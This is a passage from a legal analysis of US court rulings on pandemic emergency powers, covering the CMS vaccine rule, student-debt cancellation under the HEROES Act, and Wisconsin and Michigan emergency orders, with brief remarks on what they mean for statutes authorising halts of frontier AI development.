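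Missouri and the other challengers replied that the provisions allow only technical rules about running the programs. The majority answered that the department's conditions already covered how soon a doctor must examine a new patient, how hospitals obtain organs for transplant, who may operate radiology equipment and how many hours of supervised practice a dietitian needs. Hospitals also had to run programs to control infectious disease. At oral argument Missouri's lawyer conceded that the secretary could require "all kind of infection control measures", which made it harder for the state to explain why vaccination was different.

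The department had never required staff vaccination before, but the majority did not think this mattered. It reasoned that the secretary had never faced an infection problem on this scale, and that the department had seen little need for a federal rule because states commonly required health workers to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles. Medical organizations overwhelmingly supported the new requirement, which the majority took as further evidence that it was a predictable kind of health regulation.

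### Was the authority any clearer?

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett, thought the government had pieced together its authority from minor provisions. CMS relied on separate statutes for 15 kinds of facility. Five of those statutes did not mention health and safety, and most of the others mentioned it only at the end of a definition. The hospital provision, for example, first requires round-the-clock nursing, clinical records, bylaws and the like, and then "such other requirements" as the secretary finds necessary for patients' health and safety. Thomas read that last phrase as covering only requirements similar to those before it. Only the statute on long-term care mentioned infection control, and those facilities employed only 10% of the workers covered. He added that Congress knew how to authorize compulsory vaccination clearly, because it had done so for Peace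 Corps volunteers.

Thomas's argument is strong, particularly after the eviction case, in which the Court had let a list of specific items limit a broad grant of power. He was asking it to do the same here. The majority gave a practical answer about the five silent statutes, which covered under 3% of the workers. It saw no reason to let "the infusion-clinic tail wag the hospital dog". It said less about the list. It could fairly have answered that the list is more varied than Thomas allowed, since it includes round-the-clock nursing, which protects patients, and a requirement aimed at their safety fits beside that.

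Thomas also invoked the major questions doctrine, and the majority's failure to respond is the largest gap in its opinion. If the government needs unmistakable authority to tell 84 million people to get vaccinated or tested, it arguably also needs it to tell 10 million to get vaccinated or lose their jobs. The majority may have thought the statute was clear enough to pass the test, or it may not have considered the rule major. Because the majority didn't explain, its opinion is a less useful guide to how large an emergency measure may be before the doctrine applies.

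Justice Alito, writing for the same four justices, objected that CMS had skipped public comment. OSHA's statute expressly let it do so in an emergency, whereas CMS relied on a general exception for "good cause". Vaccines had been widely available for ten months before CMS acted. The agency took almost two months to write the rule after the president announced it, and gave facilities another month to begin complying. Alito thought this was too slow for an agency that claimed it could not wait for comments. The majority accepted that the rule would prevent infections and deaths during the coming winter, and did not think two months was unreasonably long to prepare a 73-page rule.

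### Whether the difference is principled

| | OSHA's rule for large employers | CMS's rule for health workers |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory text | Emergency standard where workers face "grave danger" and the standard is "necessary" | Requirements "necessary" for patients' "health and safety", in most of the statutes cited |
| Fit with the agency's mission | Partial: OSHA protects workers, but they faced the same virus outside work | Close: CMS must ensure that facilities protect their patients |
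| Precedent | Nine emergency standards before the pandemic, none as broad; no vaccine mandate | Long-standing infection-control conditions; no vaccine mandate |
| Breadth | 84.2 million workers in almost every industry | About 10 million workers in 15 kinds of health facility |
| Who was regulated | Private employers with at least 100 employees | Facilities in Medicare or Medicaid |
| Conditions accepted in return for money | No | Yes, by the facilities, though not by each worker |

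Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted against OSHA and for CMS. Of the other seven justices, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan would have allowed both rules, while Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett would have blocked both. The outcomes therefore differed because Roberts and Kavanaugh distinguished between the cases. Neither wrote separately to explain his votes, so the explanation has to come from the two unsigned opinions.

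Some of the reasons in those opinions do not distinguish the two cases. A nurse cannot undo a vaccination at the end of her shift any more than an accountant can, and the CMS rule did not let her choose a weekly test instead. The Court also seems to have treated the lack of precedent unevenly. Neither agency had required vaccination before, but the Court held this against OSHA and excused CMS because the pandemic was unprecedented, which was equally true for OSHA. The contrast makes more sense if the relevant precedent is vaccination rules in general, since health workers were used to them and most other workers were not.

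The better reason for the different outcomes is how closely each rule fit the danger named in its statute. Congress told the secretary to protect patients in the facilities it pays for. Those facilities bring sick people into close contact with staff, so unvaccinated staff create a danger that the facility can reduce. OSHA's rule covered many workplaces that added something to the general risk of infection, but the agency made little attempt to identify the ones that added most. A principled judge could treat the two rules differently for that reason. The majority's suggestion that OSHA's authority was obscure while CMS's was plain is harder to accept, because the wording of OSHA's emergency provision supported its rule at least as well as the wording of CMS's statute supported the other.

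The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog interprets the CMS decision as fulfilling the Court's promise that targeted rules could stand. This is only loosely true, since CMS acted under different statutes than OSHA. A better test would have been a challenge to OSHA's own standard for health-care employers, which applied to workers whose jobs exposed them to infected patients.

The funding arrangement helped CMS, though it is hard to tell how much. Facilities knew when they joined the programs that detailed health conditions applied, and CMS was adding to them. A federal order to a business that has made no such agreement is a greater intrusion. But the majority first asked whether Congress had authorized this condition, and it did not suggest that an agency may attach any condition it likes to federal money. Thomas thought the arrangement made little difference to the workers, who faced dismissal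 if they refused vaccination. Funding conditions also apply only to those who take the money. If Congress has authorized it, the government might use them to impose safety requirements on an AI developer that sells to federal agencies, but the developer could avoid them by giving up those sales.

Agencies considering an AI halt are more vulnerable to the arguments about mission and precedent. The first such order will have no precedent, and an agency that normally regulates something else will have to explain why frontier models fall within its mission. A statute that made halting AI development the agency's job would answer both objections. Without a halt statute, an agency would do better to choose its targets by the danger they pose than by a convenient measure such as company size, although even a narrow order needs a statute that covers the danger.

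### What OSHA did next

OSHA withdrew the emergency standard on 26 January 2022, before the Sixth Circuit had finished the case. It said it did so after evaluating the Supreme Court's decision, as the law firm Morgan, Brown & Joy reported in *OSHA Formally Withdraws Emergency Temporary Standard Vaccine-or-Test Rule for Large Employers* (2022). The text remained a proposal for a permanent rule, but OSHA said it would prioritize a permanent COVID standard for health care. In March it reopened public comment on that narrower rule and scheduled a hearing for April.

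In the meantime, OSHA could still use its ordinary powers against individual employers who exposed their workers to the virus. As Szymendera notes, it could enforce its existing rules on respirators and the Act's requirement that every employer under its jurisdiction keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

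## Student debt cancellation under an emergency statute

In August 2022, the Secretary of Education announced that he would cancel about $430 billion of federal student debt under the Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act of 2003 (HEROES Act). The Supreme Court ended the plan on 30 June 2023, when six justices held in *Biden v. Nebraska* that the Act did not authorize it. The Secretary had seemed to have a firmer legal basis than the CDC or OSHA, because Congress had written the Act specifically for wars and national emergencies and expressly let him "waive or modify" student aid rules.

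### What the Act was for

In 1991 Congress let the Secretary relax student-loan rules for troops serving in the Gulf War. It passed a similar law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The HEROES Act replaced these single-emergency powers with a general one. The House passed it by 421 votes to 1, and the member who voted no later said he had done so by mistake.

Legislators were thinking mainly of soldiers. The Act's opening findings, in the U.S. Code's *Short title; findings; reference*, describe reservists and National Guard members who leave their families and jobs to serve. But the operative provision, the U.S. Code's *Waiver authority for response to military contingencies and national emergencies*, also applies to any national emergency the president declares. It lets the Secretary waive or modify "any statutory or regulatory provision" on federal student aid as he considers necessary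 for certain purposes, chiefly to ensure that the emergency does not leave "affected individuals" worse off financially in relation to their loans. Those individuals include anyone who lives or works in a declared disaster area, which during the pandemic meant the whole country.

The Act does not limit the amount or duration of relief. The Secretary can act by publishing a notice, without the public comment that rules normally require, and need not consider borrowers case by case. He must report to Congress on the effects within 15 months of first using the power.

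Before the pandemic, education secretaries used the Act to make minor changes. In 2003 the department issued two dozen waivers and modifications. One allowed borrowers to qualify for public-service loan forgiveness even if the emergency had interrupted their service. Others reduced the number of tax forms or extended deadlines. The department issued more in 2012, which were similarly limited.

The first large use of the statute came in March 2020, when Secretary Betsy DeVos suspended payments and interest on all federally held student loans. Congress required her to continue the pause through September, and two administrations then extended it repeatedly. Justice Kagan later put its cost at over $100 billion. The last four months of 2022 added $20 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Suspending Student Loan Payments and Canceling Debt* (2022).

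### The cancellation plan

In January 2021, shortly before President Trump left office, the department's lawyers concluded that the Secretary had no power to cancel student debt on a mass scale. Their successors withdrew that opinion in August 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion.

The plan would have canceled up to $10,000 in debt for each borrower who earned less than $125,000 in 2020 or 2021 ($250,000 for a married couple filing jointly), and up to $20,000 for those who had received a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students in financial need. About 43 million people qualified. Roughly 20 million would have owed nothing, and the median debt of the other 23 million would have fallen from $29,400 to $13,600.

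The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the cancellation at about $400 billion in present value. This was less than the $430 billion of debt to be canceled, partly because the government would have forgiven some of that debt anyway under repayment plans tied to income. The office called its estimates "highly uncertain". A University of Pennsylvania model, which the Supreme Court majority cited, gave a range of $469 billion to $519 billion.

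The department justified the plan by predicting that borrowers below the income limit would otherwise fall behind or default more often because of the pandemic's economic effects. A few weeks after the announcement, President Biden said the pandemic was over.

### Who could sue

A federal court may hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning that the challenged policy has caused or will soon cause them a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. Disagreeing with the policy is not enough, as SCOTUSblog notes. When several plaintiffs sue together, the case can proceed if one of them has standing.

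The landlords and employers in the earlier cases could easily show an injury, because the government had restricted what they could do. Debt cancellation gives people money, so it is much harder to find someone it injures. Two borrowers tried to show an injury, arguing in part that the department might have adopted a more generous plan under a different statute if it had invited public comment (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*). A district court in Texas accepted their case and struck down the plan, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result on the same day as *Biden v. Nebraska*. The Court objected that, on the borrowers' theory, "anyone who might benefit" from a program the government had not adopted could sue (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Department of Education v. Brown*).

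A district court also dismissed a suit by six states for lack of standing. An appeals court disagreed and blocked the plan nationwide while the case continued. It based standing on the plan's effect on the Missouri Higher Education Loan Authority (MOHELA), a public corporation that the federal government paid to collect payments on about five million accounts. Closing many of those accounts would have cost MOHELA an estimated $44 million a year in fees. The Supreme Court majority held that this was an injury to Missouri, because the state had created MOHELA to help students pay for college, appointed most of its board and could dissolve it.

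Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, replied that MOHELA kept its own money, paid its own debts and could have sued in its own name but chose not to. It also did not help Missouri's attorney general, who had to file public-records requests to get its documents. Her objection has some force, since the lost fees would never have come out of the state treasury. The majority relied on a 1953 case that let Arkansas sue over an injury to its state university, but Arkansas owned that university's property, and Missouri had no comparable claim on MOHELA's assets.

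If Missouri had never set up a loan company, the Court might not have ruled on whether the $430 billion program was legal, although the states' other theories of injury, which it left undecided, might also have given them standing. An unlawful emergency measure can survive because nobody has standing to challenge it, or because those who do choose not to sue. A developer facing an AI halt would clearly have standing. People who believe an official should have halted a dangerous model would usually struggle to show that they were injured themselves, so courts are likely to hear far more challenges to excessive halts than to failures to order a halt.

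### The power to "waive or modify"

The majority began with the statute's word "modify". In a 1994 telecommunications case, the Court had held that the word means "to change moderately or in minor fashion", and dictionaries mostly agreed. The department's modifications before the pandemic had also been minor. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, said the new plan was a modification only in the sense that the French Revolution "modified" the status of the nobility, a comparison he took from the 1994 case. Congress had allowed the Secretary to cancel loans only in specific situations, such as death, permanent disability, bankruptcy, the closure of a school or years of public service, and the plan extended cancellation to nearly every borrower in the country.

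The Secretary replied that he could also "waive" rules, a stronger power than modifying them. The majority accepted that he could remove a legal requirement entirely, as an earlier secretary had done with the rule that students must ask for a leave of absence in writing. But it could not identify a requirement he had removed here. No single provision of the Higher Education Act of 1965, which governs the loans, obliges borrowers to repay, and the government conceded that "waive" in the HEROES Act did not mean waiving a loan balance. By contrast, other provisions of the loan laws expressly let the Secretary waive amounts that students had to return. The government argued instead that he had waived the conditions limiting cancellation to particular groups. But removing those conditions would not create a $10,000 limit or an income test, which required the power to modify that the majority had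 already found too weak.

The government's last argument from the text was that "waive or modify" grants more power than either verb does alone. If the Secretary may eliminate a rule completely, he should be able to reduce it to any lesser extent. The government also argued that he may write new terms, because his public notice must include the terms "to be applied in lieu of" the old ones. The majority answered that he had written a new section of the law. The old cancellation rules were still in force, so he had neither eliminated nor reduced them. The majority called the notice provision a "humdrum reporting requirement" and said any new terms in the notice had to stay within the power to modify.

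The majority is persuasive about "waive", mainly because of the government's concession. Its reading of "waive" and "modify" together is weaker. Suppose a borrower must complete five years of public service before the government cancels his loan. On the majority's reading, the Secretary could abolish the requirement in an emergency or perhaps shorten it by a few months, but it is doubtful whether he could cut it to one year. Kagan thought Congress "would not have written so insane a law". The majority also counted the income test and the dollar limit against the plan, although both made it smaller than unconditional cancellation.

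The Supreme Court majority said that the text alone decided the case but, as with the eviction ban, added the major questions doctrine. The plan's cost was about ten times the figure that had counted against the eviction ban, and equal to almost a third of the government's annual discretionary spending. Congress had considered more than 80 bills on student loans in 2019 and 2020 without enacting mass cancellation. The government argued that the doctrine should apply only when an agency regulates people, not when it gives them benefits. The majority refused to make that exception because control of spending is among Congress's most important powers.

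### Writing a law for an unknown emergency

The government argued more broadly that Congress had left the Secretary's power vague on purpose, and Kagan developed this argument in her dissent. Congress had twice passed laws for a particular crisis, then decided that it did not want to legislate again for each new one. A House committee explained in a 2003 report that the Secretary would be able to grant waivers "not yet contemplated" if unforeseen problems arose. Kagan thought the majority was demanding that Congress list in advance every kind of relief an emergency might require, along with the amounts and recipients, which nobody could have done.

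Kagan's example was a terrorist attack with a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Chicago. Millions flee the city and lose their homes and jobs, but their student-loan bills keep arriving, so the Secretary cancels $10,000 for each affected borrower. Kagan thought the Act obviously allowed this, since Congress had passed it with such attacks in mind. She argued that the same words therefore had to allow the COVID plan. The plan was much larger, but so was the emergency, which had led to over $5 trillion in federal relief spending.

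She also distinguished the plan from the eviction ban. The CDC had acted far outside its usual field, whereas the Education Secretary ran the loan program and had used the central provision of a statute that had no other function. The majority's only real answer was the size of the plan. It wrote that the question was "who has the authority" to act, and doubted that Congress would have unanimously let one official cancel $430 billion of debt "as a pandemic winds down to its end".

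Legislators in 2003 could have decided whether the Secretary could cancel debt even though, as Kagan rightly says, they could not have predicted COVID-19. The government has only a few ways to help a borrower in trouble. It can delay his payments, reduce the interest or write off some of the loan. Congress already knew about all of these, and could have named cancellation in the Act while leaving the type of emergency open. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said in 2021 that the president could postpone student debt but not forgive it.

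If a statute lists the permitted measures, a court may reject any that the legislature forgot to name. This is a smaller problem when there are few possible measures. Legislators cannot know how a frontier model will be dangerous, but they can say whether an official may stop a training run, withdraw a model from the market or restrict its use inside the company. On this view, a halt statute should describe the danger fairly broadly and the permitted orders specifically. It is less clear how much Congress must also say about the scale of a measure. The majority did not say whether the words "cancel loan principal" would have been enough for a plan of this size.

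The Court could have ruled more narrowly, on whether the plan was necessary. The Act allows only relief that is necessary to keep an emergency from leaving borrowers worse off, and the states argued that the plan went beyond this. The plan treated a borrower whose pay had risen during the pandemic the same as one who had lost his job. In a footnote, the majority wrote that the Secretary faced a "daunting task" in showing that cancellation was necessary, because the department had already found the payment pause sufficient, but it did not decide the question. Kagan disagreed with the footnote but would have preferred a ruling on that ground, because it would have left the power intact for a better-designed plan. The Court had also declined to decide whether OSHA's rule was "necessary".

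The two readings of the Act would leave a future Secretary with very different powers:

| Measure | Majority's reading | Kagan's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a paperwork requirement or extend a deadline | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pause payments and interest for all borrowers | Left open | Allowed |
| Cancel $10,000 for each victim of a dirty bomb | Not addressed; Kagan thought it barred | Allowed |
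| Cancel $430 billion for 43 million borrowers | Barred | Allowed |
| Give more relief than the emergency makes necessary | Barred | Barred |

Kagan thought the majority's reasoning made the payment pause unlawful too, because the pause was hardly a minor change. She was probably too pessimistic. The loan laws set interest rates and repayment terms in detail, so a Secretary who pauses payments and interest can at least identify the provisions he is waiving. Cancellation for the Chicago victims is harder to defend under the majority's reading. It might avoid the major questions doctrine because it would be far smaller than the COVID plan, but it would still create a new ground for cancellation that Congress had not adopted.

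Her own reading limits the Secretary's power, but how much depends heavily on how closely courts check his findings. If judges simply accept his claim that relief is necessary, he could cancel almost any amount of debt during a national emergency. If they require evidence that the emergency caused the harm and that cheaper relief would not fix it, her reading gives him flexibility within limits.

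### The second attempt

On the day of the ruling, President Biden announced that he would try again under the Higher Education Act, which lets the Secretary compromise or release the government's claims against borrowers. The two borrowers who had lost in the Supreme Court had argued that the department should have considered that statute. The Volokh Conspiracy remarked the next day that they might get what they wanted.

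The new route was slower because the HEROES Act's exemption from the usual rulemaking process no longer applied. The department had to negotiate with representatives of borrowers, schools and lenders before it could propose a rule. In April 2024 it published proposals for narrower groups, such as borrowers who owed more than they had originally borrowed. Relief for people in financial hardship, another part of the program, would have cost about $7 billion, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Analysis of President Biden's New Plans for Student Loan Debt Relief* (2024).

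Missouri and several other states sued before the department had finished the rules. A federal judge in Missouri blocked them in October 2024, and the department withdrew its proposals in December, a month before the administration left office. No appeals court decided whether the older statute allowed the new plan. That statute's power to release claims was arguably closer to debt cancellation than the emergency statute's power to "waive or modify" rules. But the administration had spent ten months defending its use of the emergency statute and ran out of time to test the older one.

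## Wisconsin's stay-at-home order and repeated emergency declarations

The HEROES Act excused the Education Secretary from the usual rulemaking process. Wisconsin's health department believed its own emergency statute did the same for a statewide stay-at-home order. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed 4–3 and struck down the order. The following March, in *Fabick v. Evers*, the court held by the same margin that the governor could not extend an emergency past a 60-day limit by declaring a new one.

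### Emergency Order 28

Governor Tony Evers declared a health emergency on 12 March 2020. On 24 March, at his direction, the head of the state's Department of Health Services, Andrea Palm, ordered residents to stay at home until 24 April. On 16 April she issued a second order, Emergency Order 28, to last until 26 May. Unlike the first, it relied only on the department's own powers over communicable diseases, not on the governor's declaration.

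Order 28 confined everyone in Wisconsin to their homes, with exceptions. It banned travel, closed businesses that Palm did not consider essential, and prohibited gatherings of any size between households. Schools had to stay closed for the rest of the year. Golf courses could open, but driving ranges and miniature golf could not. Anyone who disobeyed risked 30 days in jail, a $250 fine or both. Four days later, Palm issued another order that set conditions for lifting the restrictions in phases but gave no end date.

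The Wisconsin Legislature sued directly in the state's highest court on 21 April. The justices heard argument on 5 May and ruled on 13 May.

### When an order counts as a rule

Under Wisconsin law, a "rule" includes any "general order of general application" that an agency issues with the force of law to carry out a statute. To make a rule, an agency must normally give notice, hold a hearing and publish it. The agency can use a shorter procedure in an emergency, but the rule then expires after 150 days unless a legislative committee extends it. Palm admitted that she had used neither procedure, so her order could be valid only if it was not a rule.

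Palm accepted that Order 28 was a "general order" because it covered the whole population, but argued that it lacked "general application" because it responded to a single, temporary situation. Chief Justice Roggensack, writing for the majority, relied on a 1979 case about floodplain zoning in one county. In that case, the court held that a measure has general application if it describes the people it covers in general terms and new people can join the class, as buyers of floodplain land could. Order 28 met this test because it also applied to people who entered Wisconsin after it took effect. The majority added that the legislature had written 72 exemptions from the definition of a rule, including one for certifying trapping instructors, but none for these health orders.

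Justice Hagedorn dissented. Many Wisconsin statutes define a "general order" as one that applies throughout the state, so he thought an order of "general application" must also govern future situations. The health statute also lets the department "promulgate and enforce rules or issue orders", and both rules and orders may cover the whole state. If every statewide order is a rule, it is hard to see why the legislature mentioned statewide orders separately. The legislature's lawyer had effectively conceded that the department could impose the same restrictions on Milwaukee County without making a rule. Hagedorn observed that the department could then presumably issue 72 identical orders, one for each county.

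Hagedorn has the better reading of the text, since the majority never explained what kind of statewide order would not be a rule. But Palm's test would have exempted almost any emergency order, because every emergency is a particular situation. The majority's test is easier to apply and harder for an agency to avoid.

Under the majority's test, an order to halt one named company's model would not be a rule, because Wisconsin exempts orders directed at specifically named persons. An order to halt all training above a set computing threshold would be a rule, because it would also bind any developer who later crossed that threshold. *Palm* binds only Wisconsin courts, but a legislature elsewhere could avoid the same dispute by specifying in its halt statute the procedure for each kind of order.

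### Criminal penalties and the limits of the health statute

A separate provision made it a crime to willfully violate a department order. The majority held that nobody could go to jail for violating Order 28, because a statute or a properly adopted rule must define a crime specifically enough to give fair notice. Palm's lawyer admitted that a prosecutor would need to prove only that the defendant had broken some provision of the order, which meant that Palm had, in effect, defined the crime by herself.

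Hagedorn objected that neither side had made this argument and that more than a dozen other Wisconsin provisions attach criminal penalties to agency orders. Justice Dallet pointed out in her own dissent that the state's lawyer had conceded that the court could limit enforcement to civil fines. So although the threat of jail helps explain why the majority insisted on rulemaking, it was not a good reason to strike down the whole order.

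The majority then held that Order 28 would have been unlawful even if no rulemaking had been necessary. The health statute let the department quarantine people it suspected of being infected, but Palm had confined everyone. She had also banned travel within the state under a power to guard against disease entering it. The majority found nothing that permitted her to close businesses. It declined to say exactly what the broadest provision, on "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases", allowed.

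The majority based this narrow reading partly on a 2011 state law that forbids agencies to enforce any requirement that a statute or rule does not "explicitly" require or permit. The law resembles the major questions doctrine, except that the legislature wrote it and it applies to small measures as well as large ones. Justice Kelly went further in a concurrence, writing that the health statute would violate the separation of powers if it gave Palm this much power.

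Dallet replied that the statute also authorizes orders "for the control and suppression of communicable diseases". The majority quoted those words but did not explain why they did not authorize a stay-at-home order. She also had a precedent from the influenza pandemic. In October 1918, the state health officer closed schools, theaters and other gathering places across Wisconsin, and people largely avoided company for almost three months. This precedent is closer to Order 28 than anything OSHA could cite for its vaccine rule, although it supports closing gathering places better than it supports confining people to their homes.

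### Whether there was time to make a rule

The dissenters' main practical objection was that even the emergency procedure was too slow for responding to a virus. Dallet counted 11 to 13 steps. Before it can issue the rule, the department must draft a statement of the rule's scope, get the governor's approval, publish the statement and get a further approval from the official or body with policy-making powers. A legislative committee may also demand a preliminary hearing, which adds several days to several weeks.

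According to the briefs, the whole process takes between 18 and 49 days. The legislature's lawyer suggested 12, but he counted only the first eight steps and assumed officials could finish some of them in an hour, a minute or even "about a second". Hagedorn thought even 12 days was "far too long in a real emergency". He added that the department would apparently need another rule whenever it wanted to change the first.

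The majority replied that a governor's emergency declaration lasts 60 days, which is "more than enough time" to make a rule. This is a fair answer for Order 28, which Palm issued five weeks after the declaration. If the department had started writing a rule on 24 March, when it issued its first order, it could have finished before that order expired, provided the process took closer to 18 days than 49. The answer is much weaker for the first order, which would also seem to be a rule under the majority's definition, as Hagedorn noted. The majority suggested that a governor can act alone at the start of an emergency, as he would in a forest fire, but did not say whether he could order people to stay at home.

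The legislature itself had asked for a delay of at least six days so that the department could write a replacement. The majority refused, trusting that the two sides had been working on a replacement while the case was pending. Roggensack wrote separately that she would delay enforcement until 20 May, and Justice Ann Walsh Bradley complained that "it can't be both ways." All three dissenters also wanted a delay, so Roggensack's vote would have been enough to order one.

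The ruling took effect at once, and only the school closures survived. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that neither the governor nor the legislature had yet offered a replacement. Some local governments issued their own orders instead. In *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*, the law firm Axley reported that Dane County, which includes Madison, had adopted the text of Order 28 with changes to two definitions. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020), no other state's stay-at-home order had ended because of a court decision.

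### The 60-day limit

Evers's own declaration had expired two days before the *Palm* ruling. Under the state's emergency statute, quoted in Jeré Fabick's *Petitioner's Reply Brief* (2020), a state of emergency "shall not exceed 60 days" (Michigan's limit was 28 days) unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can extend an emergency or end it early by joint resolution.

The legislature never extended any of Evers's emergency declarations. He let the first lapse, declared a second 80 days later, on 30 July, and declared a third in September. In February 2021 the legislature revoked the emergency then in force, and Evers immediately declared another. Three months earlier, his lawyers had told the court that declaring a new emergency right after a revocation might raise separation-of-powers problems, but they dismissed that scenario as "rank speculation", according to *State Supreme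 Court Ends Evers' Never-Ending Emergency Orders* by the MacIver Institute, a conservative think tank.

Fabick, a Republican donor, agreed that COVID-19 was an emergency and did not contest the first declaration. He challenged the later ones, which supported the statewide mask mandate. Hagedorn, who had voted to uphold Order 28, wrote the opinion against the governor. He described the statutory power as "expansive, but temporary" (quoted in PBS Wisconsin, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Confirms Time Limit on Governor's Emergency Powers*). As Moore (2021) explains in *Fabick v. Evers*, a brief for state legislators, the court held that a governor may not declare a second emergency based on the same condition as the first. Otherwise, a governor could avoid the 60-day limit by declaring a new emergency whenever the last one expired, without ever needing the legislature's agreement.

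Ann Walsh Bradley dissented, joined by Dallet and Justice Karofsky. They argued that changed conditions could create a new emergency even though the disease was the same. This is most plausible for the July declaration, which Evers made as cases were rising, more than eleven weeks after the first emergency had ended. It is least plausible for February 2021, when the main change was that the legislature had voted to end the emergency. Conditions change constantly in a pandemic, so under the dissenters' approach a governor could nearly always find a reason to declare a new emergency. Under the majority's approach, the governor's emergency powers can lapse while people are still dying if the legislature does nothing.

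WPR reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down statewide mask mandate* that the mandate ended immediately, although local mandates stayed in force. A time limit on AI halts could lead to a similar dispute. If an official halts a model for 60 days and the developer then retrains it, a court would have to decide whether the new version poses a new danger or the old one. A renewal clause in the halt statute could settle that in advance.

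### Local powers and the later rulings on *Palm*

In October 2020 the health department limited most indoor public gatherings to 25% of a building's capacity, again without making a rule. In *Tavern League of Wisconsin v. Palm* (2021), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found this order invalid too. Karofsky had by then replaced Kelly, one of the four justices in the *Palm* majority, and she voted to uphold the order. But Hagedorn cast the fourth vote against it, so *Palm* remained precedent even though its original majority was gone.

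Local officials did better in court. Janel Heinrich, the health director for Madison and Dane County, issued orders between May 2020 and March 2022 that required masks and limited gatherings. Two residents and a dance studio sued. In July 2022, in *Becker v. Dane County*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld her authority 4–3, with Hagedorn again in the majority. The court also rejected the claim that the legislature had delegated too much power to local health officers, according to Justia's *Becker v. Dane County*.

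The result in *Becker* is hard to reconcile with the tone of *Palm*. The statute directs a local health officer to "promptly take all measures necessary" against communicable diseases, which is hardly more precise than the "all emergency measures necessary" in the department's statute. But the cases differ legally. Wisconsin's rulemaking law governs state agencies, not county officials, so Heinrich did not have to follow its procedures. Her orders were also enforced by civil citations, not jail, under an ordinance passed by the elected county board. *Becker* therefore leaves *Palm*'s main holding intact, but it makes it harder to argue that a broad health power is invalid simply because it is broad.

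*Evers v. Marklein* (2025) weakened *Palm*'s reasoning more. The court held 4–3 that it was unconstitutional for the legislature's rule-review committee to block or suspend agency rules, because the legislature must act through bills that pass both houses and go to the governor, as Grosz (2025) explains in *Evers v. Marklein II*. Two earlier decisions had upheld the suspension power, according to Boardman Clark's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Decision Limits Legislative Oversight of Administrative Rulemaking*. Governor Evers then directed agencies to submit rules for publication without waiting for the committee, Hamilton Consulting reported in *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues*.

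*Marklein* did not concern the definition of a rule, so a Wisconsin agency that wants to issue a statewide order with the force of law must still follow the rulemaking procedure. But the legislature had standing to sue in *Palm* partly because Palm had bypassed its power to review rules, and the legislature has now lost much of that power. The next challenge may have to come from one of the many businesses or residents the order would restrict. *Marklein* also weakens one of Dallet's objections to the emergency procedure, that the committee could suspend a rule as soon as the department had finished it.

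The 60-day limit in *Fabick* may be more vulnerable to legal challenge. The legislature extends or revokes an emergency by joint resolution, which both houses pass but the governor does not sign. The court has not decided whether this procedure is constitutional after *Marklein*. If it isn't, the legislature would need to pass an ordinary law to end an emergency early, and the governor could veto it.

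## Michigan's 1945 emergency act and the limits on delegated power

One Michigan statute limited emergencies declared by Governor Gretchen Whitmer to less than the 60 days allowed in Wisconsin, but a 1945 act set no time limit. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), six of the seven justices agreed that the 1945 act's words covered her orders, but four held that it gave her so much power that it violated the state constitution. In the federal cases on evictions, workplace vaccination and student debt, officials lost because their statutes did not clearly authorize what they had done. If a legislature tries to avoid that problem by writing a very broad AI halt statute, a court could strike it down for delegating too much power, as happened in Michigan.

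### One act with a time limit and one without

The Emergency Management Act of 1976 requires the governor to declare a state of emergency or disaster when one occurs or threatens. After 28 days she must end it, unless both houses of the legislature approve her request to extend it for a specific number of days.

Michigan passed the Emergency Powers of the Governor Act in 1945, two years after a race riot in Detroit in which 34 people died. During the riot, Governor Harry Kelly wanted federal troops but learned that he would first have to declare martial law, which would have suspended local government in the city. He instead proclaimed a "state of emergency", without any apparent legal authority, and used it to impose a curfew, close places of amusement and ban the sale of alcohol.

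The 1945 act gave later governors the authority Kelly had lacked. It applied in times of "great public crisis, disaster, rioting, catastrophe, or similar public emergency" when "public safety is imperiled". The governor could then issue "reasonable" orders that she considered "necessary to protect life and property" or to bring the emergency under control. She could make disobeying them a crime, and they stayed in force until she declared the emergency over.

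Whitmer invoked both acts on 10 March 2020. In April she asked the legislature for a 70-day extension under the 1976 act, but it extended the emergency only to 30 April. On that day she ended the emergency under the 1976 act, immediately declared a new one under it, and announced that the emergency under the 1945 act was continuing.

Three health-care businesses and a patient who could not get a knee replacement sued in federal court over Governor Whitmer's orders, which had barred the businesses from performing nonessential procedures. The case depended on state law, so the federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to interpret the two statutes, a procedure called certification.

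All seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not redeclare the same emergency under the 1976 act, because doing so would make the 28-day limit meaningless. Wisconsin's court reasoned similarly in *Fabick* the following March. Whitmer argued that she had no choice, because the act says the governor "shall" declare an emergency whenever she finds one. The justices answered that she had to declare it once and then needed the legislature's approval to continue it beyond 28 days.

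She also argued that the limit was a legislative veto, which lets legislators cancel an executive decision without passing a law. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal version in 1983. The Michigan justices replied that the legislature had set an expiry date in advance, which the 1983 ruling expressly allows, and had not canceled anything. An expiry date is therefore safer in a halt statute than a clause letting legislators end a halt by resolution.

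### Broad enough to cover the orders, too broad to stand

The challengers, backed by the legislature, argued for narrower readings of the 1945 act. They said that a real emergency must be short, and that the act covered only local emergencies such as riots. Justice Markman, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a fire that has burned for months is still an emergency, and that an emergency across the whole state is still "within the state".

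Justice Viviano, who provided the fourth vote, would have preferred to rule that the act did not apply to epidemics. He argued that "public safety" and "public health" are separate subjects in law. His reading would have ended Whitmer's orders but kept the act for riots. Markman answered that a disease that had killed thousands of people in Michigan plainly imperiled public safety in the ordinary sense of the words.

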